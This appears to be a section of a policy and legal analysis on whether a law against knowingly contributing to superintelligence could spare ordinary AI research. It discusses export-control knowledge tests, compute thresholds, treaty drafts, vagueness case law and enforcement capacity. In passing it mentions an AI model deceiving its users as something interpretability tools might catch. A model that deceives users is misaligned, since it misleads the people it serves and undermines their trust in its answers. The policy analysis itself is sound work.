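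Researchers have less protection before a case gets that far. In 2004 the FBI investigated Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo who used largely harmless bacteria in exhibitions about biotechnology. Prosecutors never charged him with a biological weapons offense, but they charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria. A judge did not dismiss the case until 2008.

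## Would a knowledge test separate ordinary AI research from research toward superintelligence?

A legislator who wanted to leave ordinary researchers alone might prefer a knowledge test to a ban on abilities. Congress could, for example, prohibit developing or supplying AI research that a person "knows will serve superintelligence". This example ignores the four ways in which a superintelligence project differs from a weapons shipment. The law would define knowledge as the EAR do, so awareness of a high probability would be enough. As in the missile rule, a project would count from its design stage even if it would probably fail. A researcher who thinks superintelligence is impossible would have no defense if she knew that a program trying to build it was going to use her method.

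The wording leaves open whose use matters. On an "anyone" reading, a researcher breaks the law if she is aware of a high probability that somebody will use her results to try to build superintelligence. On an "outside program" reading, she must know that a particular program run by someone else will use them that way, much as an exporter must know about a particular missile project. On an "own plan" reading, the law applies only if she knows that her own organization plans to use them that way.

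### Six projects under three readings

| Project | Anyone | Outside program | Own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company develops a training method that halves the computing it needs, and publishes it | Yes | Only if it knows that a particular program will adopt the method | Only if it plans superintelligence itself |
| A start-up sells AI companies training environments for coding agents | Yes | Yes, if it knows that a customer will use them in a superintelligence program | No |
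| An AI company builds a system that automates its own AI research | Very likely | No | Only if it plans superintelligence |
| A university laboratory publishes an interpretability tool, which helps engineers see how a model reaches its answers | Probably | Only if it knows that a particular program will adopt the tool | No |
| A hospital trains a model to find tumors in scans | No | No | No |
| A retailer builds a product recommender | No | No | No |

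The "anyone" reading covers all the general research in the table. Several companies have announced that they want to build superintelligence, so a company that publishes a better training method can expect at least one of them to try it. That forecast becomes more certain as the number of laboratories grows. If ten programs each independently had a 20 percent chance of adopting the method (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. An exporter's forecast about a single buyer, by contrast, becomes less certain with every step it adds. This reading would leave out the hospital and the retailer, but hardly anyone wanted to restrict them.

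The outside-program reading fits the start-up best. The start-up sells training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practices and a program scores its attempts. One might be a copy of a bank's software with a planted fault. Because the start-up has a customer, a contract and a delivery date, it can ask about the end use before it delivers, as a pump manufacturer would. If the customer says the environments are for its superintelligence program, the start-up knows the end use. More often the customer will answer, truthfully, that it is training a coding assistant to sell to banks, and the start-up will have no way to tell whether the same model will later work on the customer's own research.

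The outside-program reading doesn't apply to the company that automates its own research, because that company supplies nobody. This would give AI companies a reason to buy their suppliers. If the customer acquired the start-up, the same engineers could build the same environments for the same model, but they would no longer be supplying an outside program.

A program can also be hard to restrict even after someone has identified it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, then its most capable model, after finding preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which analyzed some of the company's training work, Astra-class models' use of computing in that work fell by 59.2 percent over the following week. Computing for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline.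 One week at one company is weak evidence, but OpenAI also says its researchers reported finding other uses for the computing. If a law restricted work on one named program, a company might move much of that work to another model.

Under the own-plan reading, the result depends on what the company has decided. OpenAI says that it wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the same document, it says that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, and that its reasons for automating research don't necessarily make rapid self-improvement a goal worth pursuing. Both the prosecution and the defense would cite this document. This reading turns the knowledge test into a test of intent, so a rival with the same staff, chips and methods could avoid the argument by never publishing a goal.

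Congress could adopt both the own-plan and outside-program readings. The law would then cover openly declared superintelligence programs and the suppliers who knowingly help them. A company that kept improving its general models without deciding where to stop would still be free to continue.

### Research tools that are also products

The table assumes that general AI research is dual-purpose. For coding agents, the AI companies' own figures support that assumption.

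OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026, that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. The median researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's prices for outside developers. These agents include Codex, which OpenAI also sells. If the start-up's environments make Codex better at repairing a bank's software, they probably make it better at repairing research code too.

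Anthropic has published a similar measurement, using Slack messages and other internal records to rate its AI research and development on a scale from Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4 in 26 percent of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and AL5 in none of it.

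Both companies were measuring themselves, and neither agent hours nor ratings are the same as scientific progress. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude as matching skilled humans at running a well-specified experiment but well behind them at judging which goals to pursue. These systems are not yet a superintelligence program that runs by itself. But a company that publishes such figures can hardly claim not to know that its commercial coding agent also serves AI research. It could still dispute whether that research serves superintelligence.

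Anthropic also tried to separate its safety research from the rest. According to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, safety work took about 6 percent of the company's research computing in a sample week in July. The share was 12 percent for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, to keep its safety figure conservative. This convention is sensible for a company's statistics, but in a criminal law it could turn an interpretability project into prohibited research because engineers found it equally useful for making a model safer and stronger.

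### What test scores show

Test scores are a less direct measure of how far different kinds of AI research overlap. If models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in coding and general knowledge, a single score can summarize much of the difference between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation in 156 language models' scores on ten benchmark tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, put the figure at 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks. In human intelligence tests, a comparable factor typically explains 40 to 60 percent.

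The pattern may be weakening. Using four benchmarks, Krakauer found that one factor explained 92 percent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 percent among four models from after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. He treats the change as provisional because the later group is so small. Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2026 review of such studies, describes an early analysis of 29 models that found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modeling, while a later study found one general factor.

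Correlated scores don't prove that research on one skill improves another. Companies work on many skills at once, so newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, and Krakauer notes that this inflates the correlations. Most scores in his data rose together, but results on one coding benchmark were almost unrelated to results on a difficult test of general knowledge. The samples consist of general-purpose language models, so they offer no evidence on whether a tumor detector brings superintelligence closer. They do suggest that a general assistant will usually improve at several skills together, whichever customer the company selling it had in mind.

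Scores on some safety benchmarks also rise with general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) scored 26 chat models on general capability using 12 benchmarks, then measured how closely their safety benchmark results correlated with that score. The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, a conversation test used to judge how well a model satisfies human preferences, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at an average of 67.5 percent. A company could therefore raise its MT-Bench score by making its model more capable, without doing anything specific about safety.

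But Ren and colleagues also cite methods that make models more robust without necessarily making them more capable in general, so at least some safety research can be separated from capabilities research. Interpretability is a harder case because it gives engineers a tool, and a benchmark score can't show how they will use it. They might use it to catch a model that is deceiving its users, or to find out why the model loses track of long tasks and then train a better one. A university laboratory that publishes such a tool would have good reason to expect both uses.

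### Who can tell which method will matter?

A knowledge test depends on researchers being able to foresee where a method will lead. Recent work on the history of training methods suggests that they often can't.

Better methods reduced the computing needed to train a language model to a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find where those savings came from. They removed modern components from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together reduced the computing needed by a factor of only 7.9, even including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which today's language models use.

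They then trained both designs at several sizes. At an easy performance target the transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM, but at a harder target it needed 29 times less. Extending this trend to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch to early transformers saved a factor of 352. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data saved another factor of 3.7. Out of a total saving of 3,360 times, the share of those two changes on a logarithmic scale is:

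log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) ≈ 88 percent.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a method like the transformer may look unimpressive on a small cluster and show its value only at large scale. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation. They could not have become aware from those results of a high probability that the design would serve superintelligence, so a knowledge test would have let them continue. Legislators could avoid such misses by treating every promising new design as suspect, but the law would then cover most general research again.

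The numbers are uncertain because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* objects that the argument extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress so far has favored large training runs, but suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because computing budgets kept growing. If so, a limit on computing might lead them to look for methods that work well at small scale.

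Data may matter more than model design. In *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 operations, the newest collection cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, while the newest recipe cut it by 3.7. The experiment was small, used fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, and left out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress. Still, it suggests that a large part of the gain came from choosing and cleaning web pages. An engineer who writes a better text filter for a shopping chatbot would have little reason to think of superintelligence, yet her filter could help any laboratory that trains a general model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including environments like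 the start-up's.

### Systems that stay narrow

Some AI systems are separable because they are limited to a narrow task. Stockfish plays chess better than any human and can do nothing else. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict protein shapes, can't draft a letter. A typical medical-imaging model turns a scan into a tumor outline or a probability of disease, and nobody can give it a different job by rewording a request. A recommender that ranks shoes, which BIS's data-center rule exempts, is similarly limited.

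These examples are good evidence that a ban on superintelligence could spare a great deal of useful AI, but weaker evidence for a knowledge test. An official can confirm from a system's inputs, outputs and training that it only reads scans, without asking what the hospital knows or intends, so Congress could exempt such systems by describing them in the statute.

The distinction is less clear when a hospital builds its tumor detector by fine-tuning a general model. In most cases the hospital would be using general ability that someone else created without adding to it, so it should be safe even on the "anyone" reading. But if its engineers discovered and published a more efficient way to train any image model, the hospital would have the same problem as the AI company with its more efficient training method, even though the tumor detector itself is narrow.

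### How much a warning sign proves

Superintelligence projects are presumably rare among AI projects, so evidence about any one project is weaker than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 general AI research projects aim at superintelligence. Officials look for a warning sign, such as training a model to work unaided for many hours. The sign appears in 90 percent of those 20 projects and in 50 percent of the rest.

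- Superintelligence projects with the sign: 20 × 0.9 = 18
- Other projects with the sign: 980 × 0.5 = 490
- Chance that a flagged project aims at superintelligence: 18 ÷ (18 + 490) ≈ 3.5 percent

The sign is almost twice as common among superintelligence projects as among the others, but it raises the chance that a project is aimed at superintelligence only from 2 percent to 3.5 percent, which is not a high probability. For the chance to reach 50 percent, a sign that appeared in 18 of the 20 superintelligence projects could appear in no more than 18 of the other 980.

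Officials could look for several signs at once. If the signs were independent, a project would need to show seven, each as informative as the first, before the probability that it was aimed at superintelligence passed 50 percent, and fewer than half of superintelligence projects would show all seven. Real signs would not be independent, because a company building a general coding assistant for banks might well train it to work for long hours, use tools, correct its own mistakes and run experiments for ordinary commercial reasons.

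The calculation changes if officials look only at very large projects. Suppose there are 40 of these and 18 aim at superintelligence. With the same sign, the expected numbers are:

- Superintelligence projects with the sign: 18 × 0.9 = 16.2
- Other projects with the sign: 22 × 0.5 = 11
- Chance that a flagged project aims at superintelligence: 16.2 ÷ 27.2 ≈ 60 percent

Most of that increase comes from considering only large projects. A large project picked at random would already have a 45 percent chance of aiming at superintelligence, and the sign adds only about 15 points. Officials would also never look at the two smaller projects with the same aim. Even 60 percent might not count as a "high probability" under the EAR.

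An export official could fairly object that a red flag only has to prompt questions. That works for the start-up selling training environments, even when the initial chance is low, because asking a customer about its plans takes little effort. But when the research is in-house, an outsider has to ask. In the larger pool, a regulator would have to investigate 508 flagged projects to find 18, or about 28 for each one it found. Among the very large projects, it would investigate about 27 to find 16.

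Nobody knows the real figures, and they depend on how the law defines serving superintelligence. If it counts research that helps anyone build superintelligence, most of the 1,000 projects might qualify. The warning sign would then rarely flag a project outside the law, but only because the law would cover most projects.

### Why nuclear and chemical goods are easier

Supporters of a knowledge test can reply that nuclear and chemical goods are just as dual-use, and that governments have applied catch-alls to them for decades. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint-pen ink, but one reaction turns it into mustard gas. Nobody can measure how many weapons programs the catch-alls have stopped, since officials never learn of the most successful evasions. Still, exporters apply for licenses and refuse suspicious orders, and the ink trade continues.

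Part of the explanation is that the buyers are usually distinct. An ink factory and a chemical weapons plant have different premises, staff and customers, and a seller can check on them. Buyers may lie. In the late 1970s, agents for Pakistan's uranium enrichment program reportedly bought electrical inverters in Britain by saying they were for a textile mill. But the claim was about a particular mill, which someone could have gone to look for. The start-up's customer sells coding assistants and does frontier research in the same company, with the same model. Even if the start-up verified everything the customer said about its banking business, it still wouldn't know what else the model would do.

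Nuclear buyers can't always be separated by purpose, though, because a country can use the same enrichment plant to make fuel for power stations and material for bombs. Power-station fuel usually contains less than 5 percent uranium-235, while bomb material contains about 90 percent. Yet by the time uranium reaches 4 percent, the plant has done about two-thirds of the work of enriching it to 90 percent. This is the closest nuclear counterpart to dual-purpose AI research, and the US catch-all applies here if the exporter knows it is supplying an enrichment plant, whatever the buyer's purpose.

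That rule is workable because an enrichment plant is a physical facility with distinctive machinery. The largest AI training runs also need a recognizable facility, with thousands of chips and a large power supply, so a similar rule could apply to them. It would be far less useful against a team that tests new training methods on a few dozen chips.

Quantities also matter. A seller can judge whether an order of thiodiglycol is too big for an ink factory, and inspectors can compare what the factory bought with what it produced. International nuclear inspectors use 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a benchmark because they can't rule out someone making a bomb with about that much. Officials can similarly measure the computing used in a training run, but the amount doesn't reveal the run's purpose.

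A factory that turns its thiodiglycol into ink no longer has it, so inspectors can measure what is left and ask where any missing amount went. They can't track a training method this way, because a company that uses one in a shopping assistant can also copy it into a superintelligence project without changing how the assistant works.

So the comparison with nuclear and chemical goods holds for a developer's outside suppliers, including the start-up that provides training environments, but not for the developer's own researchers. They have no shipment to withhold and may well be working on the shopping assistant too.

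## Which changes to the rule would help, and at what cost?

Under the "anyone" reading, a law against knowingly contributing to superintelligence covers nearly all general AI research, including ordinary work. The narrower readings leave out much of what a company does in-house, which can include dangerous work.

The table shows how six possible changes to the rule would affect the test projects. A computing threshold, exemptions and licenses would soften the "anyone" reading. Notices and a duty to ask would strengthen the "outside program" reading. A list of techniques would replace the knowledge test. "Free" means the law would not restrict the project.

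| Repair | Faster training method | Start-up's training environments | Automated AI research | Interpretability tool | Tumor detector, recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Free if tested only on small models | Free | Covered only if it trains a large model | Free | Free |
| Exempt applications | Covered | Covered | Very likely covered | Probably covered | Free, with more certainty |
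| Notices | Covered if the company gets one | Covered if the notice names the customer | Covered if the company gets one | Free without a notice | Free |
| Licenses | Needs a license | Needs a license | Very likely needs a license | Probably needs a license | Free |
| Duty to ask | Nobody to ask | Must ask the customer | Nobody to ask | Nobody to ask | Free |
| List of techniques | Depends on the size of the gain | Unclear | Probably covered | Probably free | Free |

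### A computing threshold

Congress could apply the law only to projects that train a model with more than, say, 10^25 operations, the figure in the Sanders-Casar bill. This would exempt much of the ordinary work that the law would otherwise cover. Officials would have to know how much computing a project used, but not what anyone intended.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, chose the same kind of limit for a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it.

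The threshold misses the faster training method, which a company can test on small models. It also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in about 4.2 years and could then escape monitoring entirely. Officials would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would extend the rule to smaller laboratories.

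A developer could also hide a large run by spreading it over many sites. The draft treaty therefore requires any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues say such a cluster would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, but that assumes the chips run at nearly full speed. At 40 percent utilization it would take 18 days.

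### Exempting ordinary applications

An exemption for medical imaging or product recommendation would mainly give the hospital and the retailer certainty, since a knowledge test would rarely apply to them anyway. It wouldn't help the university laboratory or the start-up, whose products serve general AI systems.

A developer could abuse an exemption by relabelling its work. The draft treaty permits research on specific applications, such as "scientific discovery", and a company that automates AI research could claim to be doing that. To prevent this, the treaty exempts only work that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities", but officials would then have to decide whether the work advances those capabilities, a judgement the exemption was supposed to spare them.

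An exemption based on what a system can do would be safer. The data-center rule takes this approach with recommenders, excluding any that generate text or software. Officials would need access to the system and some technical skill to apply such an exemption, but they wouldn't have to predict where the research might lead.

### Notices to named programs

A notice would settle whether the law covers a particular program. The start-up would benefit most if officials published the names, because it could check a list instead of guessing what its customer was building. Fewer suppliers of ordinary products would then have to worry about the law.

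The drawback is that programs officials had not named would remain unrestricted. As in the Harbor example, officials would have to find each program in time, and find it again if the developer moved the work.

### Licenses instead of a ban

A license system lets the law cover a wide range of research without stopping all of it. The company with the faster training method could apply, explain its safeguards and proceed once licensed. The easiest way for a developer to evade the system would be to describe its work as banking software, though making false statements to a federal agency is a crime.

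Licensing would seriously delay AI research. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, taking 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. That wait may be tolerable for a shipment of pumps, but an AI team can try several training methods in a week. Requiring a license before publication would also invite a First Amendment challenge.

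Licenses would suit large training runs better because there are so few that officials could examine each new one closely. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations as of 2025. Officials would still need a standard for approving runs. Those who control missile exports can ask whether a pump makes a material contribution to a rocket, but there is no agreed equivalent for a training run.

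### A duty to ask, backed by a presumption

The data-center rule presumes that a chip seller knows of a restricted use if its customer won't provide enough information. A similar rule would require the start-up to ask what its customer will do with the training environments. It would catch more of the dangerous work because suppliers could no longer protect themselves by staying ignorant.

The customer could still give a truthful but incomplete answer, or buy the start-up. A regulator could check whether the supplier had asked, but would need access to the customer's plans to check the answer. The duty does little to control a company's own research or a tool that anyone can download.

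The draft treaty goes further. If a developer exceeds the training limits without authorization, Article II requires officials to assume that it aims to create superintelligence, so they don't have to prove its purpose. American prosecutors couldn't use such a presumption in a criminal trial, because the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes a defendant's intent. The presumption could still support a civil fine or the refusal of a license.

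### A list of restricted techniques

Article VIII of the draft treaty restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification" of the agreement. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The article lists four kinds of restricted research:

- improvements to training methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed to develop such systems;
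- distributed or decentralized training that would allow superintelligence to emerge outside monitored facilities, and training methods specifically optimized to evade the computing limits;
- advances in making AI-relevant chips or their components;
- designs for more powerful or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the treaty's technical body would class each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited, and could change the boundaries. Governments would monitor controlled research and prevent prohibited research. They could not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research, including by funding, teaching or publishing it.

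Article IX covers enforcement. Each government would assign a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, penalize violations and contain accidental discoveries. International verification could include interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment and placing auditors inside high-risk organizations.

Article VIII applies regardless of what a researcher knows. That closes the gap for in-house work, but the first item on the list describes a result rather than a technique. It is unclear whether halving the computing needed is a "dramatic" reduction. At a threefold improvement each year, it amounts to less than eight months of ordinary progress. Several such gains together would plainly be dramatic, but it is possible that none of the teams responsible would have met that standard alone.

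Another version of the draft avoids this doubt by covering much more. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts any improvement to frontier methods that would increase capability or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". It also covers research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and its article on research has no exemption for specific applications. This wording clearly restricts the faster training method, but it also restricts a frontier method that only makes a shopping assistant cheaper to run.

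Neither version can name a technique that nobody has discovered. Scher and colleagues partly solve this with a list of *approved* techniques, the only ones a developer may use in training runs above 10^22 operations. A new method is forbidden at that scale until officials approve it. A developer could still invent and refine the method in smaller experiments. If the developer later evaded the limits, inspectors would have to recognize the method in the developer's code.

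The regulator would therefore need to know what researchers are doing as well as where the chips are. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. Tracking that many people is feasible, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences. Scher and colleagues also concede that a few researchers with common hardware might develop an alternative kind of AI unnoticed. They consider research restrictions normally a bad idea, and expect this one to be somewhat broad within AI, even if it does little damage elsewhere.

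### Why knowledge can't supply a missing definition

Each change to the rule also has to give fair notice of what it forbids. American courts partly accept the argument that the word "knows" gives such notice, since only people who understood what they were doing could break the law.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982). An Illinois village required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", and a shop called Flipside challenged those words as too vague. The Court upheld the ordinance and observed that a scienter requirement, meaning one of guilty knowledge or intent, "may mitigate a law's vagueness". Flipside had displayed its pipes near a book called *Marijuana Grower's Guide*, and a shopkeeper who markets a pipe for smoking marijuana has little basis for claiming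 that he had no warning.

But Illinois law already defined the illegal drugs, and Flipside claimed no uncertainty about which ones the ordinance meant. The shopkeeper's intention connected an ordinary pipe to a defined use. In a law against knowingly serving superintelligence, the use is unclear. A jury could be sure that a researcher knew her method would make a model better at mathematics and still not know whether the model is superintelligent.

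*Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007) shows how a mental-state requirement can protect people who cross a legal line by accident, once the law defines that line. Doctors argued that a federal ban on one abortion procedure was vague. According to a summary of the decision, the statute gave them an objective standard by naming anatomical landmarks and requiring a separate act after the fetus had passed one. The Supreme Court explained that the intent requirement then limited the ban to doctors who planned both steps at the outset. The closest equivalent to such a landmark in AI is a training limit of 10^25 operations.

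In *United States v. Davis* (2019), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down a definition as too vague, even though the defendants' conduct was obvious. Two men had robbed a series of gas stations while carrying a shotgun. A federal statute added prison time for using a gun in a "crime of violence", which one clause defined as a felony that by its nature involved a substantial risk of force. The clause was too vague because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate its risk. The robbers' knowledge of their own actions could not make that estimate clearer.

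A ban on research that "advances toward" superintelligence might require a similar estimate about a system nobody has seen. The comparison has limits, because *Davis* did not cast doubt on the many laws under which jurors judge the risk of what a defendant actually did. A jury could more safely decide whether a company was reckless to begin a particular training run than whether a field of research tends toward superintelligence.

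Courts also demand more clarity from some laws than from others. Rice explains in *Reforming Variable Vagueness* that *Hoffman Estates* sorted laws into blunt categories, with stricter review for criminal laws and laws that threaten constitutional rights, and looser review for economic rules and laws with a mental-state requirement. A research ban would fall into both groups, because it would regulate companies and might require knowledge, but could also send people to prison for publishing.

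The Model Drug Paraphernalia Act is a practical compromise. It gives examples of drug equipment, lists factors for deciding doubtful cases and requires intent, according to a federal appeals decision on Justia. An AI law could copy that structure, but its examples would have to show an engineer what the law covers.

### Who would enforce it?

BIS is a small agency for the work it already has. GAO, the congressional audit office, reports that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, and that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. In June 2025, BIS had 12 export control officers abroad and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

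In fiscal year 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, up from the roughly 1,400 that Congress.wiki lists for the year before. BIS says its officers abroad made about 88 percent of them, or roughly 135 for each of the 12 officers. Only 54 of the checks took place before shipment, about one for every 565 license applications.

Most checks thus take place after an item has left, to establish where it went. This can work for a server, which an inspector may still be able to find in the building, but it wouldn't work for a training method, because finding a copy in the approved project doesn't show whether there are others elsewhere.

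Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* reports that BIS requested $450 million, compared with $235 million the year before, and 1,077 new positions. These would include 290 enforcement agents but only 38 specialized engineers, who would work on export licenses and testimony. Enforcing a law that required officials to judge training methods would take many more people with that kind of expertise, and AI companies would be competing to hire them.

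### Smuggling and prosecutions

Even physical chips are hard to control, and outsiders can measure little of the smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

The government has brought some large cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chip-making equipment.

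These cases show that investigators can trace goods and payments, but they are weaker evidence that prosecutors can prove what someone foresaw about a piece of research. The bureau counts 65 criminal convictions in fiscal year 2025, but its list includes people who sent guns to Mexico and one who filed false export papers for a stolen-vehicle operation. One unusually well-documented case, Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the year's $108 million in civil penalties.

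Peters, a BIS enforcement official, thinks the fines are still too small to deter anyone. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* puts the maximum civil fine at about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction. A company that expected billions from a more powerful model might treat such a fine as a business expense, unless it also risked losing its license or its executives risked prison.

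### The cost of caution

Companies respond to unclear rules by giving up lawful business. When Flipside's owner asked the village attorney which of his goods the ordinance covered, the attorney advised him to clear a section of the shop "for his protection". The owner removed key chains, necklaces and earrings along with the pipes. The Supreme Court has said that ambiguity makes people "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they would if the boundary were clear.

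Export controls have produced similar results, as in ASML's and Anthropic's responses to government notices. Neither case shows how often companies turn away lawful customers, because a refused sale usually leaves no public record.

There are better figures for banks, which must look for signs of money laundering much as exporters must look for red flags. Congressional auditors surveyed banks near the Mexican border for a 2018 report and estimated that about 80 percent limited or refused accounts for customers considered high-risk, because those customers brought more oversight. Some of those refusals were probably sensible, but a start-up selling training environments could expect the same treatment from its cloud provider if the provider had to vouch for what the start-up's customers would build.

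Companies that refuse nobody also bear costs. BIS answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries from exporters in fiscal year 2025, 4,755 more than the year before. A new AI agency would have to answer similar questions about research, and it would have to answer them faster.

### Doubts about end-use controls

Critics often argue that officials can't verify how a technology is used once they have allowed its export. BIS accepted much of this argument in October 2022, when it began requiring licenses for advanced chips sold to any buyer in China, civilian or military. Critics can argue that if officials can't tell which laboratory will use a chip, they have little hope of telling what a laboratory will do with an idea.

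Defenders answer that end-use controls can be useful without detecting every diversion. Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, told Export Compliance Daily (*Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement*, 2025) that paperwork and end-use checks help investigators reconstruct what happened. He preferred them to built-in chip tracking, which he thought would produce many false positives and waste companies' and officials' time. His argument is persuasive for goods that pass through several hands, but weaker for a superintelligence ban, because reconstructing events afterward doesn't help if the first violation causes a catastrophe.

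An end-use rule can work when it depends on a fact someone can check. The clause below is meant to limit the knowledge test to such facts.

### An illustrative clause

**Illustration only. This text does not come from any bill, treaty or regulation.**

> (a) A person needs a license to train an AI model with more than 10^25 operations, or to add more than 10^23 operations of training to such a model. (b) A person needs a license to use a technique that the agency has listed by published rule. Each entry lapses after two years and must describe features that an engineer can check without knowing the user's purpose. The first entry is software that chooses, runs and evaluates experiments on training general AI models without a person approving each experiment. (c) No person may supply software, data, training environments or computing to a recipient knowing that the recipient will use them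 for unlicensed work that needs a license under (a) or (b). In a civil case, the agency may presume knowledge if the supplier did not ask. (d) This section does not cover a system that performs one fixed task, such as marking tumors or ranking products, and that a user cannot redirect by instruction. (e) A court may imprison only a person who knew the facts that made a license necessary.

Paragraph (c) requires a supplier to find out whether its customer has a license, which is much easier than predicting what a model will become. The paragraph does not use the word "superintelligence."

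| Project | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faster training method, published | No license | Small experiments stay below the limit, and the method is not listed |
| Start-up's training environments | Must ask the customer | Sale is lawful if the customer has any license it needs |
| Automated AI research | License | Listed technique, if nobody approves each experiment |
| Interpretability tool | No license | Not listed |
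| Tumor detector | No license | Exempt |
| Product recommender | No license | Exempt |

The clause doesn't restrict most ordinary work, but it also doesn't cover the first project, which may be the most dangerous. Officials could add the faster training method to the list only after learning of it, and by then the company would have published it. They could instead use the treaty's list of approved techniques, but university laboratories would then need permission to try new methods in fairly modest training runs.

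A developer could avoid the entry on automated research by having an employee click "approve" before each experiment. Officials could require the employee to review the experiment properly, but they would then have to judge how much review was enough. The entry might also miss OpenAI's AI research intern, which works under human direction.

The exemption also might not cover a hospital that fine-tunes a general model to read scans, if staff could still redirect the model by instruction. The hospital would probably need no license anyway, because its fine-tuning would use far fewer than 10^23 operations. But a large retailer training its own general shopping assistant could need one.

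The hardest decision is whether to grant a license to a company that wants to train a model using 10^26 operations. The clause requires the company to apply but doesn't specify when the official should refuse. If Congress wants the official to refuse models that might become superintelligent, someone still has to define "superintelligent" and decide how large a chance is large enough to justify refusal.
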